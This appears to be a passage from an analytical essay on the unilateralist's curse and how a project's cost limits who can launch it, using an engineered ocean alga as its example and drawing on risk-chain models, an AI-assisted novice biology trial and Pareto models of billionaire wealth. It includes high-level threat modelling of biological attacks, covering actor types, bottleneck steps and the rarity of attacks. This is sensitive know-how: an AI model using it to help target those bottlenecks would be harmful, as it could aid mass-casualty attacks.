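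Agreeing on who votes is harder. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that are each able to carry out the same climate project. Four promise to respect a majority vote, while the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. Including the fifth in the vote seems unfair, but excluding it would not stop it from launching the project. Restricting the vote to those able to launch may also favour launching, because those who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means. This matters especially for expensive projects, since few people spend billions on a capability they expect never to use.

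The principle could also suppress actions that turn out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider group that included the public might have supported him. They also accept that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. These points are not very reassuring when a project can't be reversed, because there is no later chance to learn whether the maverick was right.

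### Institutions

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but questions how often it applies. He thinks most cities could afford to cool the planet with sulphate particles, which would make a launch almost certain if each city decided alone. But he finds it very unlikely that one city would start such a project over the objections of the rest of the world. States already handle pollution through long, tedious negotiations in which they share information and compare estimates, and most objectors end up accepting the result, at least grudgingly.

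Institutions can also make individual errors harmless. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. The researcher may well be the most optimistic of many people screening similar molecules, but should still pass the drug on because later trials are meant to catch this kind of mistake. No such trials follow the launch of the alga, so this part of his reply does not apply to it.

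Armstrong recognises such limits, and expects the curse to matter most where disasters are rare but extreme, regulation is weak, and the technology is new. His examples include research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, and he thinks future artificial intelligence meets all three conditions. A project that has only just become affordable will often meet them too, since governments rarely write rules for something nobody could do. His argument gives good reason to expect a low q for familiar projects under established rules, but it is much weaker for unfamiliar ones. His main evidence about the cities is that a launch feels unlikely.

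Scientists have occasionally coordinated decisions about risky research themselves when no institution did it for them. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The pause lasted less than a year and covered members of one profession who cared about their standing in it.

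### What people do in experiments

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people allow for the curse. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, artificial-intelligence researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to imagined scenarios, while in others members of the public played games for money. Everyone in a group had the same goal but different information, and any one member could impose an outcome on the whole group.

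People often imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, so they sometimes held back from an outcome that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so groups imposed outcomes too often. But when only a few people could impose an outcome and they knew the stakes were high, fear of responsibility made them overdo it less.

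*Unilateralist*, a computer model Baldava wrote in 2025 for a Santa Fe Institute course, reconstructs one of the games. A prize worth either 1 cent or $1 is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses B. Each member privately receives a clue naming one of the boxes and is told the clue's chance of being right, which ranges from 51% to 100%. Members must decide how reliable a clue naming B has to be before they act on it.

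Baldava fits the players' behaviour with an average threshold of about 76% in groups of three playing for a cent. Playing for $1 raises it by 4.4 percentage points. The threshold is only about one point higher in groups of fifty than in groups of three, although the best threshold, if everyone uses the same one, is about 75% for three people and 97% for fifty. Small groups were about right, or slightly too cautious when playing for $1, while large groups were far too bold.

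If all fifty members use a threshold of 77%, the group wrongly opens box B about 94% of the time when the prize is in A. With a threshold of 97%, this happens about 6% of the time, and the group still opens B about 98% of the time when the prize is there.

These results give the cost view some unexpected support. A project that only a few states can afford leaves the decision to a small group who know they would be blamed, and people in that position showed more restraint in the experiments. Once thousands can afford the project, each may show less restraint, and there are also more possible launchers. The support is indirect, since choosing box B cost nothing and the largest prize was a dollar. A head of government deciding whether to release the alga would have expert advice and far more responsibility than the participants had.

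### When decisions are not independent

All the launch probabilities so far are for governments whose errors and decisions are independent. Real governments read the same research and consult many of the same experts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance of each government's error about the alga is common to all of them, the chance that at least one of five launches falls from 58% to about 41%, and with 100 governments it falls from near certainty to about 84%. Shared errors make the chance of a launch rise more slowly as the number of governments grows, but it still rises, because each government also makes an error of its own, and in a large enough group one of those will be big.

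A shared norm can do more. Imagine a taboo on releasing engineered organisms into the sea, which has an even chance of binding every able actor and an even chance of failing completely. If it holds, nobody launches. If it fails, K actors decide independently, each with willingness q. The launch probability is then

½ × [1 − (1 − q)^K]

This probability cannot exceed one half, however many people can pay. With q at 0.001, it is about 32% for a thousand able actors and 50% for a million. In general, the upper limit is the chance that the norm fails. Once the number of able actors, K, is large, halving that chance halves the danger, while halving K barely reduces it.

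But the ceiling exists only if the norm binds everyone. If it binds 99.9% of a million able actors, a thousand remain free to launch, and with q at 0.001 there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. Those thousand would probably have a higher q than average, because the people least likely to respect a taboo are also the most likely to want a launch.

The norm must also last. If it has the same even chance of holding each year, its chance of holding for ten years in a row is only about one in a thousand. A treaty that most states respect in most years still lowers the yearly risk, but the total risk keeps growing over a century.

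## The view that money is rarely the real barrier

Kahn's prices are for a machine that anybody with enough money could have, but the alga would be harder to get. Somebody with $10 billion would still need to find biologists able and willing to make it, keep them working together for years, and get a ship out to sea before a government intervened. On the view that money is rarely the real barrier, these difficulties exclude far more people than the price does, so a count of large fortunes greatly overstates how many actors could go ahead.

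Such difficulties lower q, the willingness term in the formula for the launch probability. There were 2,755 people and families with at least $1 billion in 2021. If one in a thousand of them wanted to launch a project costing that much, and anyone who wanted to could do so, the chance of a launch would be about 94%. But if only one in ten of those willing could assemble a competent team, and only one in five of those teams would finish before somebody stopped it, q would fall from 0.001 to 0.00002 and the chance of a launch to about 5%. These fractions are illustrative, and the strength of the argument depends on how small the real ones are.

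### A chain of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether deliberate biological attacks are more likely to come from the many people with few resources or the few actors with large resources. They use a risk chain, a model in which an actor who intends to cause a biological event must pass N steps in turn, and failing any step ends the attempt.

The chance of passing a step depends on the actor's power, which can stand for money, skill, equipment or organisation. Sandberg and Nelson assume this chance follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle, and levels off near certainty for strong ones. They also assume power is distributed across actors according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

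Write s(x) for the chance that an actor with power x passes one step, and n(x) for the number of actors with that much power. If the steps are independent and equally hard, an actor passes all of them with probability s(x)^N, so

expected successes at power x = n(x) × s(x)^N

More powerful actors are rarer (n(x) falls), but each is more likely to complete all N steps (s(x)^N rises). Each extra step increases their relative advantage. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if an event did occur, a highly powered actor would probably be responsible, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

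For example, suppose ten strong actors each have an 80% chance of passing any step, and 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance. The table gives the expected number of successes if they all try.

| Steps | Successes by 10 strong actors | Successes by 10,000 weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 100 | 94% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 10 | 66% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.4% |

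Nearly all the danger comes from weak actors when there are two steps, and from strong actors when there are six. Differences in motive have a limited effect on this. If weak actors were ten times as likely as strong ones to try, they would also account for most of the danger at four steps, but not at five.

Shortening the chain also makes an event more likely. Going from six steps to two raises the expected number of successes from about 2.6 to 106. Most of the increase comes from people who previously had almost no chance, so a government that watched only the ten strong actors would miss it.

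Real actors vary in power across a whole range rather than falling into two groups. Suppose actors become 32 times rarer with each doubling of power, and that on the lower part of the curve, each doubling makes an actor four times as likely to pass a step. With two steps, doubling power makes success 16 times as likely, which doesn't make up for the 32-fold drop in numbers, so the weakest actors are the main danger. With three steps, it makes success 64 times as likely, so stronger actors become the main danger. The very strongest are still not the most likely perpetrators, because near the top of the curve more power hardly helps, while the number of actors keeps falling.

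All of this assumes a correct measure of power, and wealth may be a poor one. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 weak actors are highly skilled and would pass each step 90% of the time, but are so poor that they rank near the bottom by wealth. Over six steps, about 53 of them would succeed, twenty times as many as would succeed among the ten strong actors.

### One very hard step

Steps are unlikely to be equally difficult, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one limits actors most. Suppose 10,000 actors each have a 90% chance of passing each of five steps, but only a one-in-10,000 chance of passing the sixth. If they all try, the expected number of successes is about 0.6. Making the five easy steps certain would raise that only to 1, but making the hard step ten times easier would raise it to about 6. A fall in price therefore matters a great deal if money is what makes the hardest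 step hard, and very little otherwise.

These cases are hard to tell apart. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) rates each of the six steps in Sandberg and Nelson's chain, from forming the intention to releasing the organism, for time, cost, knowledge, resources and safeguards. The first three steps rate low for both cost and knowledge, and the last three rate high. The ratings are rough judgements, described in the paper as "notional". But if money and skill matter at the same steps, an actor who fails at one of those steps may have lacked either.

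In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Montague argues that the hardest step in engineering an organism that could cause a global disaster is testing how it spreads. He thinks this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He reasons that such an organism must spread by itself and be unfamiliar to the people defending against it. Its spread depends mostly on its surroundings, which are far more complex than the organism, so nobody can predict it from the design alone. A developer would have to test the organism's spread under realistic conditions, and again after every change.

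He concludes that individuals and very small groups could not afford the work, while states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. The remaining danger would come from organisations that have enough money for the work but are small enough to escape notice. His examples are ideological groups that can pool the resources of many members, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

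Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson. According to his introduction, they argued that disgruntled students and amateur biologists, though individually a small threat, together account for most of the danger. Their main result in the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More* is nearly the opposite. They expect a highly powered perpetrator, with weaker actors becoming the more likely source only as the number of steps falls. Montague therefore reports their result for projects with few steps as their general conclusion. The two papers disagree less than he suggests, because in Sandberg and Nelson's model a very hard step also points to a powerful perpetrator.

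Montague starts from the premise that there is no empirical data on what modern biotechnology can do, and he gives no measurements to support his estimate of the difficulty. If he is right, his argument supports the view that cost matters at least as well as the view that money is rarely the barrier, because in his account the need for testing excludes small groups largely because they can't pay for it.

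Montague also claims that well-meaning actors could not produce such an organism, whatever their resources, because nobody redesigns something again and again by accident. This rules out accidental development, but people can deliberately design an organism to spread and still be wrong about its effects, as the makers of the alga would be. Montague replies that legitimate developers can monitor what they release and adjust it faster than problems appear. That would not work for the alga, because nobody can remove it. He would probably doubt that such an alga is possible, since he thinks self-sufficient organisms of this kind either grow slowly or thrive only in narrow habitats. But Thomas Austin's rabbits overran much of Australia without anybody testing them first. Montague's model covers engineered threats, so it excludes the rabbits, but they show that one person can cause a disaster by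 releasing an existing species.

The disagreement affects policy. Montague would put less effort into controlling access to biological tools, because any organisation able to pay for the testing could get around the controls. He would have intelligence agencies look for signs of a large testing programme instead. Sandberg and Nelson stress keeping the steps difficult and hard to bypass. If governments relaxed access controls and the testing turned out to be easier than Montague believes, small groups would face one fewer obstacle.

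### Why attacks have been rare

People who think skill is the main barrier often point out how few biological attacks there have been. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, participants in a project among Swiss life scientists observed that many of the relevant tools had existed for years, but they knew of only one large-scale case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001. In Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience attribute the rarity of attacks partly to the skill required and to limited access to facilities.

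Rarity alone can't show which barrier is responsible, because attacks would also be rare if hardly anyone wanted to carry them out. The cult Aum Shinrikyo is a more informative case because it wanted to attack and had resources. It tried to release anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, according to *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, or in 1994, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*. It also tried to carry out a biological attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both attempts failed. This is good evidence that motive and organisation are not always enough, but it comes from one group working with the knowledge and tools of the 1990s.

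Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, adds that a lone attacker would have to get the science right and tell nobody about the plan, since talking would expose him to law enforcement. He asks why somebody who wants to kill people wouldn't simply buy a gun. Having an easier option makes such a person less likely to attempt a difficult project, even an affordable one. But this reasoning doesn't apply to people whose goals a gun can't achieve, such as ending civilisation or taking carbon out of the air.

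### A laboratory trial with money removed

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Their trial also helps in judging the role of money, because participants had free use of a fully equipped laboratory and its supplies. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In these sessions they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model producing a virus.

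The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

About 94% of participants therefore failed to complete the core tasks, although they had nothing to pay for. This is direct evidence that money alone doesn't make a beginner capable, but weaker evidence that the need for skill is a sufficient defence. If 6% of beginners could succeed, that would still be a lot of people if millions tried. On the other hand, the trial covered only some of the steps in a risk chain. Participants didn't have to hide their work or do the testing that Montague considers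 hardest.

The result for AI is less conclusive than the main comparison suggests. So few people finished that a substantial effect in either direction remains possible. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

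If each of six independent steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing the whole chain would become about 7.5 times as likely. The trial provides no evidence that gains multiply in this way. In the same analysis, the estimated improvement for the three core tasks together was only about 1.3 times, again with a range that includes no effect.

As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so it can't show how much AI would help a beginner in late 2026.

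### Barriers that people can buy or that fall by themselves

Some of the disagreement about whether cost or skill is the barrier depends on what the price includes. A rich person who lacks skill can hire people who have it, and the $10 billion price of the alga already includes the biologists' salaries. Someone who counted only equipment would get a much lower figure and might conclude that money was no obstacle, even though the main expense was the staff.

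But hiring people makes a project harder to keep secret. If each of 50 employees independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is about a 36% chance that none of them does. With 200 employees, the chance is less than 2%. Higher pay might buy some loyalty, but an employee who realises that the work could kill their own family has a strong reason to report it, whatever the salary. Employees are less likely to report a project they believe in, such as removing carbon from the air.

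Governments also have less need for secrecy, because they can make the work legal within their own borders and hire openly. They don't risk arrest, though political opposition can hold them back even from cheap climate intervention. The barriers that stop a billionaire may therefore do little to stop a medium-sized country with the same amount to spend.

Barriers other than money can weaken without anyone spending money to remove them. Suppose a project takes five years and the police have a 2% chance of noticing it each month. It has about a 30% chance of going unnoticed until the end. If better tools shorten the work to one year, that chance rises to about 78%, even if the price and the monthly chance of detection stay the same.

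Tools can also replace skill. The weapons expert Jonathan Tucker predicted that manufacturers would eventually sell synthetic biology tools as kits that amateurs could use. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls the fear that amateur biology will equip terrorists one of several "myths" about the field. *Second Thoughts* accepts that AI already makes some steps easier and cheaper, though the professionals interviewed for it emphasise how much difficulty remains.

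A better tool can increase the danger by letting more people try or by making each attempt more likely to succeed. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) keep these effects separate in nine models of cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. The same approach would improve estimates of biological risk, because a trial of beginners measures only how often people succeed once they try, not how many would try.

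Montague argues that biotechnology should favour defenders in the long run, because technology can only reduce the difficulty of the early steps to zero, while defences can keep improving with no obvious limit. That may be true of diseases, for which people can develop vaccines and treatments. The argument is less reassuring for a project like the alga, because a defence might come too late, after the fisheries have collapsed.

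Even if skill and secrecy remain as hard to achieve as they are now, someone is more likely to launch a cheaper project because more people can afford it. If each of those people has a 0.00002 chance of launching it (q), as in the example of the billionaires, the chance that at least one does is about 2% with a thousand people and 63% with fifty thousand.

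## How expensive a project must be before nobody can pay

Average wealth alone doesn't determine who can pay for a project. That also depends on how large the biggest fortunes are and how easily people can combine smaller ones. If eight billion people each owned exactly the average, nobody could pay alone for a project costing twice that amount. If one of them owned everything, average wealth would be the same, but that person could pay for a project costing eight billion times the average.

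The affordability threshold, r\*, is the relative cost at which K, the expected number of people able to pay, falls to one. Calculating it requires a model of how wealth is distributed across people.

### Calculating the threshold

Large fortunes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern that the economist Vilfredo Pareto found in data on land ownership. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) defines it as a distribution in which the fraction of people with wealth above w is (w_min/w)^α, where w_min is the smallest fortune and α is the tail exponent. Each time w doubles, the number of people above it falls by a factor of 2^α, which is 4 when α is 2 and about 2.8 when α is 1.5. A lower exponent therefore means larger top fortunes.

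The threshold follows from this definition by a short calculation, which is not a published result. Write W for average wealth. When α is above 1, the average of a Pareto distribution is αw_min/(α − 1), so w_min equals W(α − 1)/α. A project with relative cost r costs rW, and somebody who can spend a share s of their wealth needs a fortune of at least rW/s to pay for it. Putting that fortune in place of w cancels W and gives the fraction of people able to pay. Multiplying by the population, N, gives

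K = N[s(α − 1)/(αr)]^α

Setting K to 1 and solving for r gives the threshold:

r\* = s((α − 1)/α)N^(1/α)

If eight billion people can each spend everything they own (s = 1) and the exponent α is 1.5, then N^(1/α) is four million and (α − 1)/α is one third. The threshold is therefore about 1.3 million times average wealth.

If wealth were instead distributed exponentially, the fraction of people with wealth above w would be exp(−w/W), so K would be N × exp(−r/s) and the threshold would be s × ln(N). For eight billion people with s = 1, the threshold would be only about 23 times average wealth.

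Converting these multiples to dollars requires an estimate of average wealth. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* covers 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's wealth. Adults in those markets owned about $518 trillion at the end of 2025. Scaling this up to the whole world and dividing it by the 8.2 billion people counted in the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* gives about $69,000 per person, including children.

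| Distribution of wealth | Threshold, as a multiple of average wealth | Threshold in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 48 million | $3.3 trillion |
| Pareto, α = 1.3 | 9.6 million | $660 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.3 million | $92 billion |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 45,000 | $3.1 billion |
| Exponential | 23 | $1.6 million |

An exponent of 1.16 corresponds to the familiar rule that the richest 20% own 80% of everything.

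The $10 billion alga costs about 145,000 times average wealth, which is $69,000 per person. When α is 1.5, that cost is below the threshold, and about 29 people could pay it if they could spend all they own. When α is 2, it is above the threshold, and K, the expected number of people who could pay, is about 0.1.

At the threshold, where the expected number of people who can pay (K) is 1, there is a 63% chance that at least one person can pay. Above the threshold, that chance falls at a rate that depends on how wealth is distributed. *Is Econophysics a Solid Science?* notes that with a Pareto tail, the wealth of the richest person follows a Fréchet distribution, which allows very large values. The chance that the top fortune exceeds x times the threshold is 1 − exp(−x^(−α)). With α at 1.5, there is a 3% chance that somebody could pay for a project costing ten times the threshold. With an exponential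 distribution, the threshold is 23 times average wealth, and the chance falls to 5% at 26 times average wealth.

### Why equal averages give such different thresholds

In an exponential distribution, each extra $69,000 of wealth divides the number of people who own at least that much by about 2.7. About one person in 22,000 owns more than ten times the average, and one in 485 million owns more than twenty times. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, each doubling of wealth divides the number by about 2.8. One person in 164 owns more than ten times the average, and one in 465 owns more than twenty times. Both distributions have the same average because the Pareto distribution has more people below the average to offset its huge fortunes.

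Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare body weight with wealth. No person weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion. A crowd's average weight therefore gives a good idea of how heavy its heaviest member could be, but its average wealth gives little idea of how rich its richest member could be.

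The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, isn't enough to determine the threshold either. It runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. *Thermodynamic description of wealth inequality in the world* (2026) points out that an exponential distribution always has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. A Pareto distribution has a coefficient of 1/(2α − 1), which is also 0.5 when α is 1.5. Two worlds can therefore have the same average wealth and the same Gini coefficient, while the threshold is 23 times average wealth in the exponential world and 1.3 million times in the Pareto world. When α is 2, the Pareto world's coefficient is 0.33, so it is more equal than the exponential world by this measure, but its threshold is still about 2,000 times as high.

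Japan shows how misleading the Gini coefficient can be. UBS estimates Japan's coefficient at 0.53, close to that of an exponential distribution, and its average wealth at about $212,000 per adult. If Japanese wealth followed an exponential distribution with that average, the expected number of people with more than $5 million would be less than 0.01. UBS counts about 164,000 people with between $5 million and $100 million.

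One explanation for the long tail is that the largest fortunes come from owning companies. *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth* (2026) derives an exponential distribution for the wealth of employees and a Pareto distribution for that of owners. It starts from the observation that the number of firms with more than x employees is roughly proportional to 1/x. A firm's market value rises with its size to the power of 0.77. If an owner's wealth tracks the value of the firm, the number of owners with wealth above w falls as w^(−1/0.77), or about w^(−1.30). The exponent of 1.30 matches one that other researchers measured for high incomes. This supports the theory only indirectly, because wealth and income need not have the same exponent, and many founders own only a small part of their companies.

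### Comparing the model with real fortunes

*Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) estimates the exponent α from lists of the 400 richest people in Norway. It takes the richest fifth of each list and divides each person's wealth by that of the poorest member of that fifth. The estimate of α is 1 divided by the average logarithm of these ratios. The estimates average about 1.30 for 2011 to 2025, with no clear trend.

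Other estimates vary more. *Fixed-k Tail Regression* (2021) finds that the exponent for the 400 richest Americans moved in the same direction as the top income tax rate between 1982 and 2017. This doesn't prove that taxes caused the change, but it shows that the exponent can change within a few decades. *Wealth Inequality and Planetary Boundaries in a Stylized Agent-Based Model* (Valade, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2026) fits curves to household surveys combined with the Forbes list of billionaires. The Gini coefficients of these curves imply exponents of about 1.2 for the United States in 2022, 1.4 for France in 2021 and 1.8 for China in 2010.

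Sinha found exponents (α) between 0.81 and 0.92 in lists of the richest Indians from 2002 to 2004, as reported in *Evidence for Power-law tail of the Wealth Distribution in India*. The formula for the threshold fails when α is 1 or less, because a Pareto distribution then has no finite average. Any real country still has an average, but the few richest people would largely determine it, so we would learn very little about anyone else by dividing a project's cost by it.

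The next table compares UBS's worldwide counts with the model's predictions for 8.2 billion people whose average wealth is $69,000. The UBS counts leave out some countries, so the true numbers are probably a little higher.

| Wealth | UBS count | α = 1.3 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $1 million | 57.5 million | 38 million | 29 million | 9.8 million | 4,200 |
| $5 million to $100 million | 7.0 million | 4.6 million | 2.5 million | 390,000 | 0 |
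| Above $1 billion | 3,302 | 4,700 | 900 | 10 | 0 |
| Above $50 billion | 37 | 29 | 3 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Above $100 billion | 19 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0 |

An exponent of 1.3 fits best, and every entry in its column is correct to within a factor of two. The exponential distribution does not fit at all, and an exponent of 2 predicts only ten billionaires.

The largest fortune provides another check on α. Elon Musk owned $902 billion on 3 December 2026, according to TASS's *Musk's wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026), which cites the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. That is about 13 million times average wealth, or slightly less if the average has risen since 2025. The chance that anyone has a fortune at least this large is about 50% if α is 1.3, 3% if it is 1.5, and about one in 86,000 if it is 2. One person's fortune is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent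 with the counts in the table.

Jeff Bezos came second with $372 billion, about 5.4 million times the average. Even if both men could spend everything they own, Musk would be the only individual who could pay for a project costing between $372 billion and $902 billion. The chance that an individual would launch it would then be the chance that Musk was willing to.

Kahn thought only the largest nations could afford projects in his top price range, which starts at about $106 billion in 2026 dollars. Nineteen people are now worth more than $100 billion, and a few private individuals have fortunes the size of Kahn's threshold, at least on paper.

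### Where the model fails

Only the richest people's wealth follows a Pareto distribution. With α at 1.3, everyone in the model owns at least about $16,000, but more than 40% of adults in the UBS sample own less than $10,000. Valade and colleagues use a variant of the distribution that starts at zero wealth, which makes the threshold s(α − 1)N^(1/α). That is higher by a factor of α, so it rises from 1.3 million to 2 million times the average when α is 1.5. Using this variant changes the threshold much less than lowering α from 1.5 to 1.3 does.

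A single exponent doesn't fit the whole tail either. In the UBS counts, the number of people falls with an exponent of about 1.4 between $1 million and $1 billion, but about 1.15 between $1 billion and $50 billion. If the lower exponent also held above $50 billion, the expected number of people would fall to one at about $1.2 trillion, somewhat above Musk's fortune. Extending the higher exponent instead would give a much lower figure.

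The World Inequality Lab's figures suggest a lower threshold, only a few hundred thousand times average wealth. The richest 56 adults own on average about 53 times as much as the richest 56,000. In a Pareto distribution, the average wealth of a top group rises by a factor of 1,000^(1/α) when the group becomes a thousand times smaller, so this ratio implies an exponent α of about 1.7. The estimates may differ partly because the Lab's figures are from 2025 and Musk's fortune nearly doubled in the following year.

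Wealth is hardest to measure in the middle of the upper tail. Valade and colleagues explain that people with between $10 million and $1 billion rarely appear in household surveys, and most are not rich enough for the Forbes list. Their fitted curve gives the richest 1% of Americans 52% of the country's wealth, compared with 35% in official figures. They suggest that fitting the curve only to people with positive wealth causes part of such gaps.

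For these reasons, the formula is more useful for showing what the threshold depends on than for estimating its value. Where lists of actual fortunes exist, counting the people on them is safer.

### How much of a fortune someone can spend

The threshold is proportional to s, the share of wealth that people can spend on the project. If Musk could spend only a quarter of his fortune, he could pay for projects up to about $225 billion instead of $902 billion. K, the number of people able to pay, is multiplied by s^α. With α at 1.3 and s at a quarter, K for the alga drops from about 240 to about 40.

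Most of Musk's fortune is in SpaceX shares. Radio Generation's *Elon Musk reclaims trillionaire status as Tesla, SpaceX shares surge* (2026) cites an estimate that he held about 4.76 billion of them. At the October price of about $167, they were worth about $795 billion, out of a fortune that Forbes put at $1 trillion. Selling most of them would require buyers with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend.

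Large fortunes also change quickly in value. Bloomberg put Musk's fortune at $813 billion on 25 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026), and at $902 billion eight days later. The difference would pay for the alga almost nine times. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, lost about $115 billion over twelve months. Someone could therefore gain or lose the ability to afford a project while its price and average wealth stay the same.

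National statistics on liquid assets don't solve the problem. UBS classes almost half of American personal wealth as liquid, but that figure includes shares people hold directly. Musk can't sell his whole Tesla stake without affecting the price, although a teacher can sell $10,000 of the same shares without doing so. For most people worth up to $5 million, the largest asset is the home they live in, and they would have to sell or mortgage it to spend that wealth.

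But s can also be higher than a quick sale would allow. An owner can borrow against shares, and a project that takes many years doesn't need all its money at once. The World Inequality Lab finds that billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8% a year over the past three decades. Someone whose fortune kept growing at that rate could spend 8% of its starting value each year without becoming poorer. Over twenty years they would spend 160% of what they started with, so s would be 1.6. If the alga took ten yearly payments of $1 billion, a fortune of $12.5 billion could cover them from growth alone. But future growth may be slower, and a fortune in a single company can collapse.

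### What groups can pay

People who can't afford a project alone may be able to pay for it together. If each member of a group has average wealth, W, and can spend a share s of it, a project costing rW needs at least r/s members. Funding the alga would take 145,000 people giving everything they own, or 7.25 million giving 2%.

Raising the money this way requires many more people to agree. If a fraction f of the world's population is willing to contribute, and these people have average wealth, they can raise fsNW, which is enough to pay for the project only if f is at least r/(sN). For the alga, about one person in 56,000 would have to give up everything, or about one in 1,100 would have to give 2%. Carbon removal might attract that many donors, since its supporters could campaign openly and would believe they were doing good. A project meant to kill people would attract far fewer, and recruiting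 them would alert the police.

Bostrom estimates that punishment may fail to deter 8,000 or more people. With average wealth, 8,000 people would together own about $550 million. Even if they all found each other and gave everything, they would have less than 6% of the price of the alga. This calculation could be badly wrong if the group included a billionaire, who could own more than all the others combined.

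The number of people who must agree therefore depends on how much they own. Bloomberg Government's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reports that a person in the poorest half of the world owns about $7,550 on average. Buying the alga would take the entire wealth of 1.3 million such people, and they could hardly give up everything they own. The same article reports that fewer than 60,000 people at the top together own three times as much as the poorest half.

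A few very rich people together can pay for far more than most of them could alone. In November 2026 the ten richest people together owned about $2.9 trillion. If they could spend all of it, they could pay for a $2.5 trillion project, but only with Musk, because the other nine owned about $2 trillion. If each could spend a quarter, the ten could raise about $720 billion, which is less than Musk's fortune on paper.

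Pooling money lets people fund more expensive projects, but any partner whose money is essential can stop the project. If a project needs three particular billionaires and each independently has a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is one in a thousand. The project is more likely to be funded if other rich people could replace them, or if one of them is good at persuading the others.

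### What states can pay

States already pool money through taxes, so what they can pay depends more on their income than on what they own. The World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality* puts private wealth at over 500% of the world's annual income and public wealth at 80% to 90%. In North America and Oceania, governments owe more than they own. Counting who could pay for a project by net worth would therefore leave out the United States government, even though it can outspend any of its citizens.

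A government's budget can exceed the largest fortune even in a country that is not especially rich. Average income worldwide is about €14,000 per person a year, so a government that collected a quarter of the income of 300 million people earning that average would receive about €1.05 trillion a year. It could collect a similar sum the next year and borrow against future taxes. Most of the money already has other uses, so s is well below 1 for states too, but a government can cut other spending or raise taxes in an emergency.

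Smaller states don't have this advantage. SDP Noticias' *Elon Musk hace historia con una fortuna sin precedentes* (2026) compared Musk's fortune, $1.05 trillion in June, with Switzerland's annual output. The Swiss government receives only part of that output each year. The World Inequality Lab also notes that one of the 56 richest people can own more than the yearly output of several countries in sub-Saharan Africa. A few individuals might be able to pay for a $100 billion project that many governments could not afford.

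A state can fund an expensive project without the agreement of millions of people, because taxpayers must pay whether or not they approve. Depending on the country, the decision may need a parliament, a cabinet or a single ruler. Companies are similar, since managers can spend shareholders' money without asking each of them. A $500 billion project may therefore need a mass movement if ordinary people have to fund it voluntarily, but only approval from a few people in a large dictatorship.

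### When the chance is exactly zero

A high price makes a launch impossible only if it exceeds everything people could pool. In principle, that limit is the world's total wealth, or 8.2 billion times the average. The practical limit is much lower. One person can sell a house or shares, but if everybody sold at once, nobody would be left to buy. The world as a whole can only put into the project the labour, materials and equipment it can spare from other uses.

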